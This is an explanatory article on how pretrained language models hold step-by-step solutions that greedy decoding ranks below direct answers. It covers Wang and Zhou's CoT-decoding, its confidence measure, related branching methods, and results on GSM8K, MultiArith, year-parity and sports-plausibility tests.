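# Latent reasoning in pretrained language models: step-by-step solutions ranked below direct answers

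## What it means for a solution to be present but ranked low

Given a text such as a question, a large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and a user normally sees just one of them. For some questions, the usual procedure picks a short wrong answer, while a less probable continuation works through the problem in steps and reaches the right one. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, found many such solutions in Google's PaLM-2 and Gemma models and in Mistral-7B, a small open model. They changed only how the response began, without retraining the models or rewording the questions. Such a model has latent reasoning in the sense that its output distribution includes worked solutions that it rarely produces.

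"Less probable" can refer to several measurements, which can rank the same two texts differently. Telling these measurements apart requires knowing the basics of how models produce text.

### From probabilities to text

Language models read and write tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, such as common words, fragments of rarer words, digits, punctuation marks and line breaks. At each step the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities, which add up to 1. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it to the text. The network then runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats until the procedure picks a special end token or reaches a length limit.

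The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

No factor exceeds 1, so a longer text tends to have a lower probability, however sensible it is.

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. This does not always produce the most probable text, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of decoding methods. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation has probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes A and produces a text with probability 0.18, even though the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

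The alternative is to sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature, written $\tau$, controls how random the draw is. Each next-token probability is raised to the power $1/\tau$, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, values near 0 approach greedy decoding, and values above 1 flatten the distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) points out that temperature acts on each step separately and so takes no account of how good a path a token leads to, a limitation that matters for reasoning.

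### Base models, and why they need "Q:" and "A:"

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token, with no training to follow instructions and no reinforcement learning. GPT-3 is the classic example. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the company trained it to predict the next word on a large body of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. On a web page, a request like that could well appear in a list of similar ones.

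Researchers who want an answer from a base model put the question after "Q:" and end the prompt with "A:". The most likely continuation is then an answer. Wang and Zhou say they use this format only because a pretrained model would otherwise continue the question. The format contains no instruction to reason and no worked example.

Models vary a lot in how much framing they need. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued the text. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often inside a suitable template. Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, perhaps because their pretraining data included questions joined to their answers. An unsuitable template can sharply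 reduce accuracy. With greedy decoding, the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B weights solved 69.0% of the MATH-500 test problems from the bare question and 0.0% inside a template written for a different model.

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which put worked examples into the prompt. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answers 27 when the sample answer in the prompt states only a result, but when the sample answer shows its steps, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. This doesn't show whether the example taught the model something or just made an existing behavior more likely. Looking for chains of thought under the plain "Q: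 ... A:" frame, which has no worked examples, removes most of that ambiguity.

### The other "latent reasoning"

Much recent work uses "latent reasoning" in a different sense, which *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) defines as multi-step inference carried out entirely in a model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the network computes on the way to its next-token probabilities. The best-known example is Coconut, introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state back in as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed back a written token, so the intermediate steps never become text. In Wang and Zhou's line of work, the steps are ordinary sentences, readable if the decoding procedure produces them.

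Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that even in ordinary models most of the reasoning happens in hidden states, and that the written chain is only a partial and sometimes unfaithful report of it. That may well be right, but it still makes a practical difference whether the model writes out the steps, and whether it does so before answering. Wei and colleagues tried prompts that made the model write a row of dots in place of its reasoning, and prompts that put the reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than asking for the answer directly. On some other tasks, Wang notes, meaningless filler tokens do preserve much of the gain from written reasoning.

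### Three ways to be "ranked below"

The following example, including all its probabilities, is invented to illustrate the measurements. The prompt is "I have 3 apples, my dad has 2 more than me, how many in total?", in the "Q: ... A:" format. The father has 5 apples, so the right answer is 8.

The most probable first token is "5", with probability 0.55, and the response then ends with probability 0.9. "Five" (0.15) and "You" (0.10) come next, and both also lead to direct answers. "We" ranks fourth, at 0.05. It leads to 40 more tokens, including the end token, which work out the father's share and add the two numbers. Each of these tokens has probability 0.9. Suppose also that the model always reasons its way to 8 after "We", whatever the wording, and never does so after any other first token.

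| Measure | Direct answer | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|
| First token | "5": 0.55, rank 1 | "We": 0.05, rank 4 |
| One exact text | 0.495 | about 0.0007 |
| The same text, averaged per token | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| All texts of that kind together | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Someone who tries several openings can easily reach a first token ranked fourth, but the first token's rank can be misleading. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied Olmo-3-7B, an open base model that solves 42% of MATH-500 unaided. When they prefilled the response with "Okay", meaning they supplied that one word and let the model write the rest, it solved 74.9%. "Okay" ranks 542nd on average among possible next tokens directly after the prompt, so trying the top ten would miss it. But a token made of a full stop and two line breaks ranks second, and the token most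 likely to follow it is "Okay", so the model can reach the same behaviour through one ordinary token.

The probability of one exact text is a much harsher test. The direct answer has 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, the reasoned one 0.05 × 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0007, a gap of about 670 to 1. Wang and colleagues split a response's probability into that of the opening $c$ and that of the continuation $y$ given the opening:

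$$p(c, y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, c).$$

In the apples example, the opening accounts for a factor of 11 in the gap. Most of the rest comes from length, since the probabilities of forty fairly likely tokens multiply out to 0.015. Averaging over tokens with the geometric mean, which makes texts of 41 and 2 tokens comparable, reverses the order: the step-by-step solution scores 0.84 and the direct answer 0.70. This correction has some practical value. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) sampled many programs per problem from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and submitted only one. Choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token beat choosing at random, while choosing by total log-probability could do slightly worse than random.

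A deeper problem with exact texts is that the exact wording doesn't matter. The same argument about apples can be phrased in many ways, which divide the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this for multiple-choice questions. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one, because that string is rare and other names for the same country take up the probability. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the effect as the total probability of all equivalent strings minus that of the one string on the list. For the reasoned answer to the apples question, the difference is 0.05 − 0.0007, so nearly all of the probability of reasoning lies outside the single text in the table. Welleck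 and colleagues make a related point about a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51. Its most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is nothing like a typical run.

The chance of sampling a text that reasons is therefore the total probability of all such texts, which is 5% in the example. Direct answers are still more likely, by 19 to 1, but that ratio is much smaller than 670 to 1.

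The chance of getting a reasoned answer from this distribution depends on the decoding procedure. Greedy decoding answers 5 every time. Ten samples at temperature 1 include at least one reasoned answer with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces the probability of "We" from 5% to about 0.7%, and the chance that ten samples include a reasoned answer falls to about 7%. Starting one response from each of the four most probable first tokens and finishing each greedily always produces a reasoned answer, because "We" is among the four and every token after it is the most probable one at its step. Wang and Zhou's method, CoT-decoding, builds on this procedure, but it also has to pick the right response from the four.

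The example is based on a real case in their paper. Given nearly the same question, Mistral-7B answered "5" under greedy decoding, but the fourth-ranked first token led to a correct worked solution. That solution began with "My dad has 5 apples", while the response that began with "We" was the wrong direct answer "We have 5 apples", so the first words of a response do not reliably indicate what follows.

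### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers usually sample responses from a model to measure how reachable a correct answer is. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over the questions in a test, so pass@1 is ordinary single-sample accuracy. On the apples question, at temperature 1, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 40%.

Estimating pass@k by drawing k responses and checking for a success is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and compute

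$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose k responses from the n, and the numerator counts the choices that contain only wrong ones. If fewer than k responses are wrong, every choice contains a correct one and the estimate is 1. *Beyond pass@k* (2026), a paper on training models to write varied programs, still treats this as the standard estimator.

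Chen and colleagues show that plugging the observed success rate $\hat{p} = c/n$ into $1-(1-\hat{p})^k$ gives a biased estimate. With n = 20 samples of the apples question and k = 10, this estimate averages 0.34 over repeated experiments, although the true value is 0.40. The formula with binomials averages 0.40. The plug-in estimate is too low on average because the curve flattens as $\hat{p}$ rises, so a batch with fewer successes than expected lowers the estimate by more than a batch with equally many extra successes raises it.

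The difference between pass@1 and pass@k can be large. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues show three of the problems, which a single sample solves with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A single attempt at the last problem would nearly always fail, but 100 attempts would solve it about 39% of the time. For one mid-sized model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because higher temperatures produce more varied samples, which helps when only one has to succeed.

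Random guessing can produce a high pass@k when a question has few possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random has a pass@10 of 99.9%. Because pass@k is based on final answers, a high score on such questions is weak evidence of reasoning.

### A missing ability or a low rank?

A base model's failing score on a test of arithmetic word problems doesn't show whether the model is unable to solve them or, like the apples model, has sound solutions that greedy decoding never reaches.

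The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every text that fits within the length limit is present in every model's distribution, including correct solutions to problems the model has no ability to solve. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would give any particular 41-token text a probability of around 10⁻¹⁹³. A claim of hidden ability therefore has to mean more than that a correct solution is present. Some computationally practical procedure that does not itself supply the reasoning must produce correct solutions far more often than chance would.

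The same ambiguity affects claims about training. OpenAI suggested in 2022 that its instruction training "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on answers that a program can check, raises accuracy much further and has revived the argument. As Wang and colleagues put it, seeing a behaviour after such training does not establish that the ability was absent before. It also does not establish that the ability was present. Finding out whether the ability was missing or only ranked low requires experiments on the base model, the simplest of which is to change the first token.

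## Trying other first tokens

Wang and Zhou, both at Google DeepMind, released their experiment in February 2024 and published it that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. At the time, researchers usually got language models to reason by putting worked examples in the prompt, telling the model to think step by step, or training it on written solutions. Changing only the first token of the response involves far less human input than any of these.

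### The procedure

The prompt is the question in the plain "Q: ... A:" format. The procedure takes the ten most probable first tokens and starts a separate response from each. Each response then follows greedy decoding until it ends or reaches a length limit, which was 128 tokens for PaLM-2. Nothing is random, so a second run produces the same ten responses. Wang and Zhou number the responses from k = 0, the ordinary greedy response, to k = 9, which starts from the tenth most probable token.

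Some branches are useless because a base model with no instructions may write nothing, repeat itself or repeat the question. Wang and Zhou discard empty responses, responses that run to the length limit and responses that end in a question mark. For Mistral-7B, they also remove text that resembles passages from its training data. None of these filters uses the correct answer.

### Glasses and birth years

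The first example comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Kylar wants 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs 60% of that, or $3. He pays 8 × $5 + 8 × $3 = $64.

PaLM-2 Large, the biggest model in its family, answered "$60.00" under greedy decoding. Branches 1, 2 and 7 also gave 60, either as a bare number or in a short sentence. Branch 9 began "We can calculate the price of 16 glasses" and solved the problem. It priced all 16 glasses at $5 each, for a total of $80, then subtracted the $16 saved by a 40% discount on eight of them to get $64. This method is sound, though not the most obvious one, and neither the prompt nor the word "We" suggests it.

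In the second example, the question is whether the actor Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. Language models are bad at such questions. Wang and Zhou cite earlier work in which even GPT-4 did no better than chance when asked directly. PaLM-2 Large's greedy response was that Cage was born in an odd year. Branch 3 was "1964, an even year" and branch 7 was "Cage was born in 1964, an even year." Both are correct, and both state the year before its parity, so the model can work out the parity from a number already in the text.

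Branches 1 and 4 also end in "even", but they don't give a year, so those answers could easily be lucky guesses. The branches that include 1964 are better evidence because the answer depends on that year. The glasses problem is a stronger case because its answer, 64, is hard to guess.

Wang and Zhou list all ten branches for Mistral-7B on the apples question. Branches 3 and 8 work out the father's share and reach the correct total, 8. Six others answer 5, one answers 3, and one repeats the question. One of the six correctly calculates the father's apples, "3+2=5", but doesn't add the speaker's.

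### What happens with more branches

Wang and Zhou also varied the number of branches. Accuracy on the pretrained models generally rose as they considered more first tokens, up to ten. They measured accuracy on a single answer, which their method selects by the model's confidence in it, without knowing which answer is right. Adding branches can never reduce the chance that at least one is correct, but it also adds wrong answers that the method could select. If the lower-ranked branches had contained only wrong answers, accuracy would have stayed flat or fallen. The rise therefore suggests that correct solutions often start with tokens ranked below the first few.

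*GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from GSM8K questions on which the greedy branch was wrong. On these questions, the second-ranked first token led to the right answer 8% of the time, the third-ranked 2%, the fourth 13%, the fifth 23% and the tenth 44%.

The glasses problem suggests that this happens because the most probable openings are often different ways to start the same direct answer, such as a dollar sign, a bare number, or the name of the person in the question. If one of them leads to a wrong answer, the others probably do too. Luo and colleagues chose questions on which the top-ranked token had failed, so their result doesn't show that low-ranked tokens are better in general.

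The number of branches matters much less after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example instructions and responses, including many worked solutions. For the tuned version of Mistral-7B, trying more first tokens did not reliably help. Wang and Zhou infer that tuning moves most of the reasoning paths into the first few branches. A model that learned to reason from scratch during tuning could also show this pattern, but the base models already had worked solutions in lower-ranked branches, which is evidence against that explanation.

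### Why ordinary sampling rarely gets there

Random sampling should find these solutions eventually, but ten samples can easily miss a first token that branching is certain to try, as in the invented apples example. Wang and Zhou found that sampled responses to the plain question had little variety in their first tokens because the models strongly favoured direct answers. Sampling works well when the prompt includes worked examples, because they make the model likely to begin with reasoning.

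Sampling also adds randomness at every token, so a 60-token solution has 60 chances to include a bad one, and a single wrong digit can ruin the result. First-token branching uses no randomness and departs from the model's top choice only at the first token. When Luo and colleagues replaced it with sampling at every step, keeping the rest of their method and the number of responses fixed, accuracy on GSM8K fell by more than half.

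How rare the good openings are depends on the model and the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Olmo-3-7B, 28% of the unaided responses began with a full stop, a paragraph break and "Okay", the opening that works so well for that model, so ten samples would almost always include one. But their prompt asked for a step-by-step solution instead of using the plain question-and-answer format, and Olmo's training data included many synthetic reasoning examples.

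### Branching later in the response

A procedure could also branch at a later token, such as the fifth. Wang and Zhou found that later branch points usually produced less varied responses, because everything after the branch depends on what the model has already written. If a response to the apples question begins with "5", changing a later token is unlikely to lead to the correct answer.

A chain of thought that comes after an answer may not correct it, as one of their examples from the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B shows. John has 20 guests who will each eat 2 hot dogs, he has 4 left over, and a pack of 6 costs $2. He needs 36 more hot dogs, which is 6 packs, or $12. The greedy response began with an answer of $16, gave flawed reasoning that came to $8, and then repeated $16 in the last line. Branch 1, which began "Let's break down the problem", got $12.

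Year parity is the exception, where branching partway through a response can work, according to Wang and Zhou. The likely reason is word order. In "Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year", the answer comes near the end, so a branch after "born in" can still continue with "1964". On this reading, the branch has to come before the answer, which for arithmetic questions is often the first thing the model writes.

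Wang and colleagues tested position more directly by inserting "Okay" at the start of different paragraphs in Olmo-3-7B's responses to MATH-500 problems. Accuracy was 38% with no insertion. It rose to 69–71% when they inserted the word at the start of the first or second paragraph, and fell to 23–30% when they inserted it at the start of any of the third to sixth.

### Skipping down the list and backing up

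Luo and colleagues designed their method to deal with the clusters of similar wrong answers near the top of the list. They take the first tokens at ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55 and 89 instead of the ten most probable. These are Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the previous two, so the gaps between them grow. The search still uses ten responses, but it reaches the 89th token instead of the tenth. This makes sense if the wrong answers fill a limited stretch at the top of the ranking.

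In one example, the model has to name the category that includes the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War. It answers with some version of "diplomatic initiatives" in the first three branches and "international treaty formation" in the fifth. In the eighth, it correctly answers "historical wars" and explains that each was an armed struggle. But when asked to classify three Russian buildings, the model gives acceptable answers in the first three branches and wrong ones in the fifth and eighth. Skipping ahead helps only when the top-ranked tokens lead to bad answers. It seems to help overall, since going back to consecutive ranks lowered scores by about four to six points in four combinations of model and test.

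The second part of their method repairs a response after it has started. It finds the first point, from the third token on, where the probability the model gave to the token it wrote dips below 0.2 and then recovers. It then goes back to the token just before the dip, tries two alternatives there and completes each greedily. When asked what position the American football player Von Miller plays, one model wrote "defensive end", with dips at "plays" and "defensive". Restarting before the first dip led to the right answer, "outside linebacker", but restarting after "defensive end" had appeared only produced more text about defensive ends.

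Luo and colleagues measured the effect of backtracking with Gemma-7B on SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage. Without backtracking, 52.7% of responses contained the correct phrase. Going back at the first dip raised this to 54.6%, while going back at a random point lowered it to 52.0% and going back late lowered it to 51.8%. The gain is small, and SQuAD tests looking up facts more than reasoning in steps, but the pattern agrees with the earlier results. Branching is useful just before the mistake, and branching later is worse than not branching.

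### Branching where the model is uncertain

Other recent methods choose branch points by entropy, which measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a response into several where the entropy is high. A further filter, based on the network's attention weights, is meant to skip places where only the wording is in doubt. The tree stops splitting at 20 responses. With the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model on MATH-500, branching at random points at the same rate did significantly worse, which suggests that alternative solutions tend to separate at uncertain tokens. Results also got worse with a stricter entropy threshold. The paper attributes this to later branching, but the evidence about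 position is less clear because a stricter threshold also changes which tokens qualify.

*Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) varies the number of branches instead, following one continuation where the model is confident and up to five where it is not. The method explored an average of 598 branches per problem on GSM8K, 840 on MATH-500 and 1,018 on SciBench, a set of college science problems that the model mostly failed. The harder tests thus had more uncertain points, although longer answers may explain some of the difference. This is only indirect evidence about hidden solutions, because the method searches for whole responses that are more probable than the greedy one, not for correct solutions that are improbable as a whole.

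Both teams tested instruction-tuned models, which normally start reasoning without help. For a base model, entropy could be a poor guide to where branching matters most. If the model gives nearly all the probability to starting with a number, entropy at the first token is low, and a method that branches only where entropy is high won't branch there. First-token branching avoids this problem because it tries alternative first tokens however improbable they are.

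### What one good path in ten shows

Trying ten different first tokens gives the model ten attempts at a problem. A person who then searches those attempts for a good one is doing part of the work, so it is unclear how much credit the model should get for one success.

A correct answer among ten branches is little evidence by itself that a model can solve year-parity questions. It is stronger evidence on open-ended arithmetic, where the possible contribution of luck has a simple upper limit. If a model could not solve word problems at all and each branch hit the right number by accident 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten branches was right would be at most 20%. In Luo and colleagues' data, the tenth-ranked token alone led to the right answer on 44% of the questions that greedy decoding got wrong. This figure doesn't benefit from choosing among ten attempts, because the rank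 is the same for every question.

The procedure also contributes very little content. Picking one of ten tokens conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is not enough to specify the price of the glasses, let alone the steps. After "We", every token in the $64 solution was the model's most probable choice, so the solution's low rank comes from its opening.

Accuracy depends on which tokens open the response. Wang and colleagues tested ten random openings on Olmo-3-7B to see whether any odd start would help by disrupting the model's habit. Some openings were two random tokens, and others were a paragraph break and one random token. Accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 27% to 47%, compared with about 42% for no opening and 77% for the paragraph break with "Okay". They had picked the "Okay" opening in advance, using 30 training problems and no answer key, and then used it on every test problem,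 so the search can't have found the test answers.

Failing to find a good path is much weaker evidence than finding one. If ten branches all fail, the model may lack the ability, or a useful opening may rank below the ten that were tried. For SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, Wang and colleagues' search through likely openings never turned up "Okay", although the reasoning examples in its training data start with that word. When they supplied it themselves, accuracy on HumanEval rose from 17% to 46%. For Llama-3.1-8B, no opening they tried raised MATH-500 accuracy above 2%, but the model scored 19% with four worked examples in the prompt. Luo and colleagues got large gains from first-token branching with the same model on the easier GSM8K problems.

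Even if one of the branches is correct, we still have to identify it, and a majority vote can pick a wrong answer instead. Wang and Zhou show five branches for the glasses problem, and four of them give the wrong answer, $60. In the apple problem, six of Mistral-7B's ten branches give the wrong answer, five apples.

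## Choosing a branch by its confidence in the answer

Wang and Zhou measure the model's confidence in each answer instead of counting votes. When a branch works through the problem first, the model usually puts nearly all its probability on one answer when it writes that answer, whereas in a branch that answers immediately, the probability is spread over several candidates.

### The gap between the top two tokens

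At each position in the answer, take the probability of the most likely token and subtract the probability of the runner-up. Answer confidence, written Δ, is the average of these gaps:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{|A_k|} \sum_{t \in A_k} \left[ p(x_t^1 \mid x_{<t}) - p(x_t^2 \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

Here $k$ is the index of the branch, $A_k$ is the set of positions its answer occupies, $x_t^1$ and $x_t^2$ are the two most likely tokens at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is everything before that position, including the question. Δ ranges from 0, when the two tokens tie at every position, to 1, when the model is completely certain.

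Suppose the answer "60" is two tokens, "6" and "0". In a direct answer, "6" might have probability 0.31 and the next most likely token 0.27. "0" might then have 0.42 and the next most likely token 0.40. The gaps are 0.04 and 0.02, so Δ, their average, is 0.03. These probabilities are invented, but a Δ this small is realistic. In the glasses problem, PaLM-2 Large's greedy answer of $60 had a Δ of 0.029, and the worked solution that reached $64 had a Δ of 0.994.

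The formula uses only the tokens in the answer, so an unlikely opening like "We" doesn't lower a branch's score, though it would lower it a lot if branches were ranked by total probability.

Wang and Zhou also tried using the probability of the top token alone, which did slightly worse. Unlike the gap, this measure can't distinguish a top token at 0.5 with a runner-up at 0.45 from one at 0.5 with the rest spread over thousands of tokens. They decided against entropy because they considered it inaccurate for large vocabularies. When Luo and colleagues later replaced the gap with entropy in their own version of the method, Gemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21.8% to 18.3%.

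### Locating the answer and adding up branches

Computing Δ requires identifying the answer tokens. For Mistral-7B, Wang and Zhou used the last number in the response, or the last "even" or "odd" for year parity. For PaLM-2, they added "So the answer is" to the end of each branch, let the model continue, and searched the original branch for the text of the continuation. If they found it, they computed Δ there. If they didn't, they dropped the branch on maths problems and scored the continuation itself on other tasks. For yes-or-no questions, they compared the total probability of "yes" and "true" with that of "no" and "false", because the model could give high confidence to a reply such as "We don't know".

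The simplest way to choose is to take the branch with the highest Δ. Since tiny changes in the probabilities can change which branch that is, Wang and Zhou also propose adding up Δ over all the branches that give the same answer $a$:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_a = \sum_{k:\ \text{answer}_k = a} \Delta_k$$

This is a vote weighted by confidence. In the glasses problem, the four branches shown with an answer of $60 have a combined weight of only 0.177, so the single branch with $64 wins easily.

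Another example involves Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, which earns her $18. Four of PaLM-2's ten branches reach 18, with a total weight of 3.49, and three reach 14, with a total of 0.24. Two others set up the right calculation but get it wrong, answering 20 and 10. Their confidence is middling, at 0.56 for 20 and 0.42 for 10.

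Adding up the confidence of branches that give the same answer can also make things worse. In Mistral-7B's branches for the apples question, the two that correctly answer 8 have a total Δ of 1.887. Five of the branches that answer 5 have a total of 1.970, so the weighted vote gets the question wrong, although the single most confident branch (0.956) gets it right. Nearly half the weight for 5 comes from a branch that stops at the father's apples, "3+2=5", with a Δ of 0.902. Its high confidence is reasonable because the arithmetic is correct, even though 5 is not the answer to the question. Over all of GSM8K, the choice between the two rules hardly matters: using the weighted vote instead of the single most confident branch raised Mistral-7B from 25.1% to 25.3% and PaLM-2 Large from 63.2% to 64.1%.

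### Does Δ find reasoning or correct reasoning?

To compare Δ with other selection rules, Wang and Zhou used PaLM-2 Large to generate ten branches for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and each year-parity question.

| How the response is chosen | GSM8K, first 100 | Year parity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Highest total probability | 37% | 55% |
| Highest probability after correcting for length | 51% | 57% |
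| Highest answer confidence (Δ) | 72% | 95% |

Choosing the branch with the highest total probability does worse than greedy decoding, presumably because it favours short texts, which are mostly direct answers. Correcting for length helps on GSM8K but not on year parity, where a reasoned response like "1964, an even year" is about as short as an unreasoned one.

Wang and Zhou read the most confident branch for each of the 100 GSM8K questions and found a chain of thought in 88 of them. Only 72 of the chosen answers were right, so at least 16 branches contained a chain of thought but reached a wrong answer. The evidence that Δ selects branches that contain reasoning is therefore stronger than the evidence that the reasoning is sound.

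Luo and colleagues' figures leave the same question open. They compared branches at several ranks on 100 GSM8K questions that greedy decoding got wrong. Average confidence was between 0.62 and 0.74 for correct branches and between 0.09 and 0.20 for incorrect ones. The difference is large, but many of the incorrect branches were probably direct answers, which tend to have a low Δ anyway. Comparing correct and incorrect branches that all contain a chain of thought would be more informative.

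### Accuracy on full tests

The most direct test of the method is whether it beats other ways of decoding from the same model and the same plain question. On GSM8K, Wang and Zhou got these results with the base version of Mistral-7B:

- 4.9% with top-k sampling, which draws each token from the ten most likely
- 6.4% with top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens that together have 90% of the probability
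- 6.7% with beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial texts as it goes
- 7.5% with sampling at a temperature of 0.7
- 9.9% with greedy decoding
- 12.9% with self-consistency, which samples ten responses and takes the most common final answer
- 25.1% with CoT-decoding

CoT-decoding generates ten responses per question, so self-consistency is a fairer comparison than greedy decoding. CoT-decoding also roughly doubles Mistral-7B's self-consistency score, though the model still gets three quarters of the questions wrong. The pattern is similar for PaLM-2 Large, which scored 34.8% with greedy decoding, 40.6% with self-consistency and 63.2% with CoT-decoding. The instruction-tuned version scored 67.8%, so changing the decoding procedure gave most of the improvement that tuning did on this test.

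Gains on easier problems were larger. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems, CoT-decoding raised the base Mistral-7B from 14.3% to 45.7%. On year parity, it raised the score from 35.0% to 66.0%. The 35.0% is well below chance for a question with two possible answers, perhaps partly because some greedy responses never mention parity. Asked about the actor Daniel Portman, the model wrote only "1992". So some of the gain may come from choosing responses that answer the question at all. Wang and Zhou marked the answers against the birth years that Mistral-7B gave when asked, since it couldn't reliably recall the real ones. The test therefore measures whether the model can use the birth years it gives, and provides little evidence about whether those years are correct.

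The instruction-tuned Mistral-7B also improved, from 31.2% to 38.2% on GSM8K, 37.8% to 66.5% on MultiArith and 62.2% to 73.5% on year parity. Wang and Zhou found that the tuned model still sometimes answered without writing out the steps.

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with Mistral-7B and two other open models. They added Sports Understanding, a task in which the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. A sentence about a baseball player earning a trip to the penalty box, for example, is implausible. The last column shows their own method, GCoT-decoding, which scores branches differently.

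| Test and model | Greedy | Self-consistency | CoT-decoding | GCoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 10.5% | 16.3% | 21.9% | 18.0% |
| GSM8K, Gemma-7B | 11.6% | 17.2% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% | 28.5% | 36.3% | 41.7% |
| MultiArith, Mistral-7B | 16.0% | 21.7% | 40.6% | 31.3% |
| MultiArith, Gemma-7B | 18.7% | 22.9% | 43.8% | 22.8% |
| MultiArith, Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 46.9% | 72.3% | 74.3% |
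| Sports, Mistral-7B | 49.6% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| Sports, Gemma-7B | 61.2% | 63.9% | 68.4% | 65.2% |
| Sports, Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 54.6% | 51.0% | 58.0% |

The arithmetic results replicated. CoT-decoding about doubled greedy accuracy on GSM8K for all three models and beat self-consistency every time, but by a smaller margin than in the original paper. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, the margin fell from 12.2 points to 5.6, partly because self-consistency did better in the replication.

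On Sports Understanding, Gemma-7B gained seven points, but Mistral-7B gained only one and Llama-3.1-8B lost a little. A plain majority vote did better for both Mistral and Llama. Under greedy decoding, these two models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They may not have known enough about the athletes for any branch to help, or there may have been good branches that selecting by Δ missed. The accuracy figures alone don't show which explanation is right.

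### Confidence or copying?

Δ may be high after a chain of thought because the model is repeating a number it has just written, which is easy whether or not the number is right. The worked solution to the glasses problem calculates "64" and then ends with "Kylar needs to pay $64", where the repeated number is the one counted as the answer. Mistral-7B's branch that only repeats the apples question has a Δ of 0.722. Wang and Zhou's filters discard that branch, but it shows that predictable text can get a high score without answering anything.

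Literal copying can't be the whole explanation. In "Cage was born in 1964, an even year", the branch doesn't mention parity before "even", yet Δ is 0.978. The apples solution with a Δ of 0.956 mentions 5 and 3, but not 8, before it gives 8 as the answer. In the problem about Janet's eggs, the branches that wrote out the multiplication by $2 and got 18 had a Δ above 0.99, while one that went straight from nine eggs to $18 had a Δ of 0.584. The model seems to be more certain when the preceding text leaves it less to work out.

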